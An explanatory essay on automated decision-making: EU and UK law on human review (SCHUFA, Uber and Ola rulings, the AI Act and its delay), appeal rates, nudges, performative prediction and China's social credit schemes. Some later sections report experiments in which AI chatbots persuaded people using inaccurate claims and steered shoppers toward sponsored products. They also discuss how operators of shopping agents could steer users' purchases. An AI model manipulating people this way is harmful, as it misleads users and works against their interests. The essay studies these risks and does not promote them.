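A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

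This left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

The CJEU looked at what lenders did with the scores. According to the German judges who referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. SCHUFA then needs one of the three exceptions and must give people an explanation. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring, but it left the German court to examine whether German law properly authorised it, which the German judges seriously doubted.

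By this reasoning, an agency's override rate can become legal evidence. Polish advisers changed 0.58% of the profiles their program produced, and a court could well conclude that such a program makes the decisions. But the ruling gives no figure for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Another court might be unsure how to rule if staff departed from the score in one case out of ten. A lender could also tell its staff to overrule a few scores a month for appearance's sake.

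### An explanation a person can use

For years, legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions one only in its preamble, which isn't binding. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the binding articles require much less, perhaps only a general description of the system.

An Austrian dispute over a phone contract largely settled how much a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as too low. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the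 algorithm isn't enough, since few people could understand it. The court suggested telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

If the letter gave Ruth an explanation like that, saying that her balance had been above the savings limit for three weeks and that her payments would have continued if it had stayed below, she would know at once to send the undertaker's invoice. But when a model combines dozens of features, many different changes could reverse the outcome, and the organisation chooses which to mention. For example, it can truthfully tell an applicant that she would have qualified with €300 more income, without mentioning that her postcode also counted against her.

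Companies often answer requests for an explanation by pointing to trade secrets, and agencies worry that fraudsters will learn how to avoid detection. The CJEU allowed for these concerns but did not let the organisation decide what to withhold. A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must show that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't make trade secrets override every request.

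### Drivers dismissed by an app

The most detailed rulings on what counts as human involvement come from Amsterdam. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the Court of Appeal that its software only raised the suspicion, and that two members of a risk team then examined the case and looked at other facts. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court rejected this defence for three of the drivers in April 2023 because Uber did not show how its employees had influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver had been to an interview before losing his account, and the court accepted that a human had really taken part.

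Uber's risk team worked in Kraków, according to *April 2023*, a case summary from WageIndicator, a foundation that publishes information on pay and labour law. The court had no figures on, or examples of, drivers the team had spoken to before the team decided whether to make a temporary block permanent. Uber's written procedure involved people, but the company couldn't prove that their role was more than what Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) calls "only a symbolic act".

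A court can sensibly look for an interview, which is easy to verify and gives the reviewer facts that the software lacks. But an interview doesn't prove that the reviewer had an open mind, since a company could interview every driver and ignore what they say.

The court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, that same day. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers wanted to know about ride allocation, an "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score". In these cases the judges treated assigning rides, setting prices and scoring drivers for fraud as automated decisions, so Article 22 can apply to the daily management of workers as well as their dismissal.

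The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning in court. Eurofound reports that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

The Dutch data protection authority went much further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, Uber's systems had, without human intervention, temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies that it automated permanent removals and will appeal. It told Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine was disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for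 low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one ground for deactivation, while the case spans 2018 to 2022 and includes suspected fraud. Still, the fine reflects Uber's worldwide turnover more than the number of people Uber harmed.

It also came six years after more than 170 drivers complained to the French regulator. A driver with rent due needs a human review within days. A fine doesn't repay drivers' lost earnings, so a digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

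### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly concern the person affected. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also regulates the AI system and the people who oversee it. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits.

Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

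- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border control.

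Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"), such as a bank or a benefits agency, must appoint people to oversee it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the organisation must support them in the work. If a German benefits office buys a scoring tool, the vendor must provide a way to overrule it, and the office must assign a caseworker who is allowed to do so.

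This would rule out the worst arrangements, including the Polish managers' ban on overrides. But Article 14 sets no minimum for review time or for the share of errors a reviewer should catch, and knowing about automation bias doesn't make a reviewer good at finding mistakes. A regulator could find it hard to tell whether an office complies in practice or only in its written procedures.

The Act also leaves out much of the software that has caused harm, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Australia's income averaging and South Africa's bank check would probably have fallen outside that definition, although Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction. Governments that follow the EU's example should decide whether their rules will depend on the technology used or on the effect on the claimant.

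### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk requirements were supposed to apply to most systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days before that date and delayed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

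The EU legislators justify the delay by pointing out that the technical standards companies need in order to comply are late, and so are the national authorities that should supervise the rules. A small developer who guesses what "effective oversight" means might have to rebuild the product once the standard appears, and regulators in 27 countries might each interpret the term differently.

This is a good argument for delaying the design requirements in Article 14. It's a much weaker argument for delaying Article 26, because a benefits office doesn't need a technical standard to train a caseworker and let her overrule the system. The regulation postpones both. It also softens a separate duty to train staff who work with AI, so that organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level.

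Older systems are a bigger problem. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Because one sale is enough to qualify, a company could sell a single copy of a CV-ranking program in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. The Act already had this exemption, but the delay gives developers another 16 months to use it. The exemption may also discourage them from improving a product later, since a significant design change would end it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

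The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause in regulation. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, still applies, as a case involving Uber showed a few weeks later.

In a companion proposal, the European Commission also sought to change Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have agreed at least in part, since a compromise text from the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposal then fell behind its counterpart on AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus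 Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) wrote in June that the two had "diverged sharply" after negotiators reached a deal on the AI proposal.

### Britain, platform work, California and Australia

Ruth lives in England, where the law has moved in the other direction. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell the person affected, let her make representations, give her access to a human and let her contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

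The British rules improve on the EU's in one respect. The statute itself defines a solely automated decision as one that lacks "meaningful human involvement", and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. But ministers can decide by regulation what counts as meaningful, and a government with a large backlog might be tempted to set a low standard.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. The platform may not punish the staff who oversee its systems for overriding the systems' decisions, which addresses the fear of blame that makes reviewers defer to the systems.

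Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described this process as still under way. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed the necessary law.

California's privacy regulator finished rules in 2025 for businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. These businesses must give notice beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't cover public agencies, so they don't apply to government decisions about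 benefits such as food stamps.

Australia has no general right to a human decision. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions by government, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. According to Weisenberger, the government is still preparing it. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use for decisions that could significantly affect people. This includes programs that only do something "substantially and directly related" to the decision, so having a person sign off on a decision won't remove the duty, as it can in Europe. However, a paragraph in a privacy policy is easy to overlook, and claimants can't learn from it that software has refused their claim.

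### Why appeals correct few errors

An appeal can correct a wrong decision only if the person notices the error, challenges it and wins:

share of errors corrected = share noticed × share challenged × share upheld

The second term is the share of noticed errors that people challenge, and the third is the share of those challenges that succeed. Suppose people notice 90% of the errors that hurt them, challenge 10% of those and win 70% of the challenges. Then appeals correct 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 6%, of the errors. Out of 10,000 wrong decisions, 9,370 would remain uncorrected.

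In this illustration, a tribunal that made no mistakes would help only 270 more people. If twice as many people appealed and the success rate stayed the same, another 630 would win. An agency that wants to correct more errors through appeals should therefore probably look first at its letters, forms and deadlines.

American health insurance shows the same combination of few appeals and many successes. KFF, a health research organisation, found that private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. That is about 306,000 reversals, or nearly 10% of all refusals. People insured through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces appealed fewer than 1% of their refused claims that year and won a little under half of those appeals.

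People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win by sending a document that was missing the first time, so a high success rate doesn't mean that most refusals are wrong. It's also impossible to say what share of errors the appeals corrected without knowing how many unchallenged refusals were wrong. Appeals fixed about 35% of all the errors if 20% of the unchallenged Medicare refusals were wrong, but only about 12% if those refusals were wrong as often as the challenged ones. An insurer or agency could estimate this error rate by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

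Officials and their critics have argued for half a century about how to measure reversal rates on appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. The reversal rate was 58.6% of contested decisions by one count and 3.3% of all decisions by another. In Britain, tribunals overturn roughly two-thirds of the decisions that reach a hearing about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Ministers prefer to say that tribunals have overturned only about 4% of all decisions made after an assessment. Claimants appealed about 8% of those decisions. Both overturn rates can be accurate, but neither measures how often the original decisions were wrong.

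The timing of an appeal can matter as much as the result. Ruth won hers but went six weeks without money. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. In *Mathews*, the Court declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits. It told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of an error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Under this test, the case for a hearing before payments stop is stronger when a system makes many mistakes.

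Even a successful appeal may leave the faulty rule in place. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member of an Australian tribunal, ruled in several cases that Centrelink could not prove a debt by averaging someone's income. The government did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about them, and the scheme continued for another two years. An agency that loses such a case should have to look for everyone else to whom it applied the same rule.

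### Is there a right to a human decision?

These laws rest on two ideas, that people catch errors and that it's degrading to have a machine judge your life. The European Commission had errors in mind, among other things, when it prepared an early version of Article 22 in 1992. It worried that a computer's output looks so objective that officials would give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. That concern was well founded, but it also makes human review a weaker remedy, because the official who is supposed to check the computer may trust it too much.

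If accuracy were the only reason for a right to human review, the right should not apply where software decides more accurately alone than with a human reviewer. The American law professor Aziz Huq comes close to this position in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that there is a good general argument for such a right and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Human judges and officials have prejudices, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a model's. An applicant with a foreign name might prefer a decision from a program that has passed a test for discrimination to one from an official who has not.

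Supporters of the right reply that a claimant is more than a member of a statistical group. Reuben Binns, a British computer scientist, argues in a paper on human judgment in algorithmic loops that individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits. A model can use only the features it is given, and those features may all miss what is unusual about a case. The argument applies well to Ruth, whose problem was a fact that no database contained.

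People also appear to value being heard for its own sake. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set their work target, some only after the experimenter had announced it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who had no say did. This supports the dignity argument, but it also shows how an agency could abuse hearings. A friendly hearing that never changes a decision might leave people more satisfied with their treatment without making them any better off.

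Human review meant to protect dignity can also lead to more errors. In the earlier example, a reviewer checked 10,000 decisions and left 85 more people with a wrong result than the software alone would have. Someone who defends human review on grounds of dignity should be willing to say whether it justifies those 85 errors. They should also consider that a silent three-minute check does little for anyone's dignity, and that many of the 10,000 people never knew a person had looked at their file.

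A right to request human review after a refusal is easier to defend than a rule that a person must make every decision. People who ask for a review tend to have better grounds than those who don't, and they can give the reviewer information the software didn't have, so the review is more likely to improve accuracy. The claimant is also heard by somebody who can change the result. The weakness of this right is that so few people use it. An agency could partly make up for this by phoning people before it refuses them, which would have taken Ruth's caseworker perhaps ten minutes.

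## How scores, defaults and recommendations steer behaviour

Ruth won her appeal, but six weeks without income led her to tell her cousins never to pay money into her account again. The rules allow her to receive gifts, and nobody ordered her to stop them.

### Four channels

Software can steer people through presentation, price and access, anticipation, or delegation.

Presentation includes the order of search results, which box is already ticked on a form and how a reminder is worded. If a bank's website starts listing its own loan above a cheaper one, more customers will probably take the bank's loan, even though both loans are available on the same terms as before.

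Scores can change the price people are offered, or whether they are offered anything. A lender's model can lead it to offer Ruth a loan at 30% interest instead of 10%, or to refuse her. An insurer can raise her premium, and a shop can set a personalised price, based on what they know about her.

Anticipation is when people adapt because they expect a system to score them. Ruth does this when she turns away her cousins' money, and so does a courier who skips lunch because he thinks the app is counting the minutes, whether or not it is.

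With delegation, an AI agent chooses for its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy a washing machine for under £400 and find out which model it chose when the machine arrives.

Only presentation normally counts as a nudge, because a nudge leaves every option open without changing the incentives much. A higher interest rate is an incentive, and a refusal removes an option. Anticipation also works through incentives, since Ruth is trying to avoid a penalty. When an agent has authority to buy, its user makes no purchase decision that could be nudged, although she gave it that authority and can usually withdraw it. An experiment on where to put the fruit in a cafeteria therefore reveals little about what people will do to keep their benefits.

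### The hypernudge

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) that data and computing had made nudges much more powerful. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps suggests a route to each driver and works out a new one from the driver's current position if the first is ignored. Yeung calls such personalised, continually adjusted guidance a hypernudge. The operator can change what people see in response to their own behaviour or to trends in the whole population, and a single change can affect millions of people.

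Yeung puts automated decisions in a separate category, coercive design, because the machine issues the decision. The same software can fall into both categories. A fraud flag nudges the caseworker, who can ignore it, but it coerces the claimant if it suspends her payments while she waits.

Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful but does not measure their effects. The paper examines whether they are legitimate and leaves aside critics' doubts about whether nudges work. The claim about their power depends on how strong ordinary nudges are and how much personalisation adds, both of which researchers have since tested.

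### Predictions that change what they predict

A system designed only to forecast people's behaviour can also steer it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change the outcome they predict. For example, a low credit score can raise a borrower's interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Suppose that 6% of a lender's customers would default if it charged nobody extra for risk. The lender does charge for risk, and the higher repayments push some people into default. If *p* is the default rate it predicts, and each percentage point of predicted risk causes another ε points of defaults, then

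actual default rate = 6% + ε × *p*

Let ε be 0.4. The lender first predicts from old data that 6% of customers will default and sets its charges accordingly, so 8.4% default. It retrains the model on the new data and predicts 8.4%, but the higher charges raise the default rate to 9.36%. Further rounds give default rates of 9.74% and 9.90%, and the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%, because 6% + 0.4 × 10% is 10%.

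Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable. It is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining gives the same model again. In symbols, θ stands for the model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that people generate while the lender uses those settings, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a case *z*. The settings θₛ are stable if

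θₛ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) when *z* comes from *D*(θₛ)

The lender predicts that 10% of customers will default and 10% do, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with its forecasts. Yet four of every ten defaults happen only because of what the lender charges. An auditor therefore can't conclude from accurate predictions that a system has no effect on people's behaviour.

A stable model may not be the best one, even for the lender. If the lender predicted no defaults and charged nothing for risk, only 6% of customers would default. Its average squared error would fall from 0.09 to 0.06, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. A real lender would also care about the interest it gave up. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which repeated retraining leads to the model with the highest possible loss on the data it produces.

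Whether retraining settles at all depends on how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and γ is the minimum curvature of that rise. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. With squared error, as in the lender's case, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. If ε is 0.4, each round removes 60% of the remaining gap. If ε is 1.2, the predictions would be 6%, 13.2%, 21.8% and keep rising.

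The condition can't be relaxed in general, because retraining may never settle once ε reaches γ/β. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms also reaches stability.

Predictions can also swing back and forth. If a traffic app predicts a jam on a bridge and every driver avoids the bridge, it will be empty. The app then predicts a clear road, and everybody comes back. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which predictions alternate like this forever. Recommendations can shape users' tastes through a similar loop, and a chatbot that learns from its users may shape their beliefs the same way.

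### How much could one firm change?

A regulator may want to know how far a company could move people if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as the largest average change in behaviour that any of the firm's possible actions would cause:

*P* = max over *f* of (1/*N*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ᶠ(*u*))]

For each person *u*, *z*(*u*) is what she does now and *z*ᶠ(*u*) is what she would do if the firm took action *f*. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, E takes the expected value, and the sum runs over all *N* people.

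In this example with invented numbers, an online shop with 1,000 customers can take one of three actions to sell more of its own brand. The distance is the change in a customer's monthly spending on that brand.

| Action | Customers who change | Average change among them | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the brand first in search results | 100 | £20 | £2.00 |
| Tick "subscribe" by default | 300 | £5 | £1.50 |
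| Charge for delivery of other brands | 200 | £30 | £6.00 |

If the shop has no other options, its performative power is £6 per customer a month. The £6 comes from the delivery charge, which is an incentive. The definition covers both nudges and incentives, and it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

Because power is a maximum, measuring any one action gives a lower limit on it. A regulator that had seen only the search test could still say that the shop's power was at least £2. Hardt and colleagues suggest starting with the effect of display position, which researchers have often measured already. To extend such a result to everyone, they have to assume that what one customer sees doesn't affect what another buys.

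They also prove that a firm with little performative power gains little by steering people instead of just predicting what they will do anyway. In their model of people adapting to a score, nobody spends more on adapting than the extra value a good score gives her over her next-best option. If a loan from one lender is worth £300 to Ruth and a rival's is worth £250, she will spend at most £50 on improving her score with the first lender. Two firms with interchangeable services can drive each other's power to zero. A monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person.

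These results assume that people calculate carefully. They often don't, but the point about alternatives probably holds anyway. A customer who dislikes one shop's rankings can go to another shop, but Ruth can't go to another benefits office.

### What nudges achieve

In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread within a group. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means that the average person who got a nudge would be ahead of about 67% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if nudges did nothing.

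But experiments that work are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would put her ahead of just under 52%.

Maier and colleagues' corrected data gave little evidence for or against an average effect of nudges overall. This doesn't prove that nudges don't work, though the paper's title is easy to misread that way. Of the three types of nudge compared, only those that provide information showed strong evidence against an average effect. Changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, had an estimated effect of 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. Effects also varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't.

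Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes another correction, which put the average effect at −0.01, and questions whether any single number can be useful when the nudges differ so much. That is a fair objection to both sides, because a government can't predict the effect of its next tax letter from an average over cafeteria layouts and tax letters.

Governments' own trials are a better guide to what happens at scale. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, and they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

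The government figure implies that about 17.5% of people acted without a nudge and 18.9% with one. In a city of a million people, a nudge would lead about 14,000 more to act. That could easily justify the cost of a letter, but the great majority would do what they would have done anyway.

*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt et al., 2025) pooled 269 earlier meta-analyses, covering incentives as well as nudges. The average effect was 0.173 before correcting for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-control, whether a nudge works depends partly on whether the person already wanted the option. Telling people about the nudge seems to make no difference to its effect. Nudges may therefore be better at helping people carry out their plans than at replacing them. Requiring companies to disclose their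 nudges may also protect people less than legislators hope.

Defaults can have a much stronger effect. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea reported that 86% of new employees at an American company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. But Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed such schemes for longer in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024) and found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. The long-run effect is smaller because people change jobs, withdraw money, or would have joined later anyway. A system that strongly steers someone's immediate choice may therefore have little effect on the long-term outcome.

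### What a conversation can do

Unlike a ticked box, a language model can answer objections. The largest experiments come from a group around Kobi Hackenburg at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about politics. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale.

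Giving the models information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This weakens the case for a hypernudge but doesn't rule it out, because the models had only one conversation and a few facts about the person, such as her age, politics and reasons for her opinion. A company with years of her messages might do better.

People were persuaded by the number of factual claims, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then set AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. AI won by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached to beat it. People could hardly tell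 true claims from false ones, and how strongly they suspected a persuader of lying had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

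Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So AI may be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. However, signing a petition is easy, and the researchers had paid everyone to take part.

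Outside a paid survey, a campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents can run one too. If 10% of adults talk to the campaign's chatbot and each moves by 12.9 points, the average over all adults moves by 1.29 points. If only 1.9 points per person remain ten months later, the average shift is 0.19 points.

For this reason, Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used them. On persuasiveness alone, AI is already ahead of standard campaign advertisements, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models moved opinions more than the advertisements did.

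The calculation would be different for a chatbot that people already consult every day, because its owner wouldn't need to recruit anyone and could repeat the message before the effect faded. The experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people get tired of them. Warning people about a model's political bias may be a partial defence, since it reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28% in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

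### Prices and the expectation of a score

Incentives can steer people more reliably than nudges, because ignoring them costs money. Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Jin and Vasserman found that American drivers in such a programme were about 30% safer while the device was recording. Expecting to be scored probably prevented accidents. However, these drivers had volunteered, and people who can't refuse monitoring may respond differently.

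Personalised prices transfer money between customers as well as to the seller. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) tested them with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers are employers. Personalised prices raised expected profits by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers paid less, but the rest lost more than these customers gained. A ban would therefore raise prices for many people, possibly including poorer ones. Without a ban, a seller can charge the most to people who have the fewest alternatives or the least time to look for them.

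Personalised prices also give people a reason to hide their interest in a product. A customer who believes that looking at a flight twice raises the fare may use a private browser window or put off searching, even if the airline charges everyone the same.

### When the agent does the shopping

Agents that buy things have recently become consumer products. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts its user connects. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA.

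A good AI agent could protect its user from a lot of steering. It can do tedious work such as comparing two hundred electricity tariffs, and a countdown timer or a pre-ticked box need not influence it. It could also check whether a shop quotes a lower price to a customer it doesn't recognise.

But agents have weaknesses of their own. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues let AI models shop in a mock online store and changed details of the page. A product's position, badges and endorsements affected what the models bought, but different models tended to choose differently. Newer models may choose better, but sellers will keep adjusting their pages to whatever the popular agents tend to choose, which is another case of people adapting to a score.

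The company that runs the agent can steer its user more directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with shopping chatbots, researchers randomly designated one in five products as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick sponsored products about 20% of the time. When the chatbot only put them first, people chose them 26.8% of the time. When it actively promoted them, people chose them 55.5% of the time, even though the products carried a "Sponsored" label and the researchers had said the chatbot would promote some of them.

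People in that experiment still made the final choice. If an agent buys without asking, its operator could in principle raise the figure to 100% for every user who doesn't check. Users could switch to another agent, but that becomes harder once the first one holds their passwords, payment details and years of preferences. By Hardt and colleagues' reasoning, the operator has more power when it is harder for users to leave.

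Who pays the operator also matters. Subscriptions give a company some reason to please its users, whereas Meta has long earned most of its money from advertisers. Neither fact shows that Dots or Muse choose badly. A regulator could test this by sending identical shopping requests from many test accounts to see whether a seller's payments to the operator change what the agents buy.

### China's social credit schemes

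Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German research institute on China, explains in *China's Social Credit Score* (2022) that the Chinese government has no national score that it gives every citizen and uses to adjust their lives, although people who fear mass steering often imagine that it does. "Social credit" covers several separate schemes, many of them aimed at companies, and much of the work is not very digital.

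China's central bank keeps records of loans and repayments, much as credit agencies do elsewhere. Regulators keep files and blacklists on businesses that break rules on matters such as food safety or tax. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents. In Rongcheng, the best-known example, people started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points for their conduct. Sesame Credit, which many foreign reports confused with a government score, is a private product of the financial company Ant Group.

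The harshest scheme for individuals is a blacklist that doesn't use a score. China's Supreme People's Court publishes the names of people who can obey a court judgment, usually to pay a debt, but don't. They are banned from flying or taking high-speed trains. By the end of 2018, according to the National Public Credit Information Centre, the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, and 3.51 million people on the list had met their obligations. Some of them would have paid anyway, so the second figure overstates the effect, but a travel ban plausibly makes people pay.

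This coerces people by restricting their access, and as a side effect it gives those who know about the list a reason to pay before they are put on it. It can also seriously harm someone whom the court lists by mistake. In December 2020 the central government told agencies and local governments to impose such penalties only where laws or regulations provided for them, which suggests that some had imposed them without that legal basis.

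### The red codes in Zhengzhou

China's Covid health codes are the clearest case of officials using software to control people's movements for an improper purpose. During the pandemic, residents needed a health code on their phones to enter buildings or use public transport. A green code let them in, while a red one meant that they might have to quarantine.

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and found that their health codes had turned red although they had no known link to an infection. The city's Commission for Discipline Inspection, a Communist Party body that investigates officials, announced on 22 June that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city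 and had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them.

The commission found that two senior officials had decided on the red codes without authorisation, and it punished them and three others. People abused a system that was under their control, and a caseworker reviewing individual codes would have had to defy her superiors to help.

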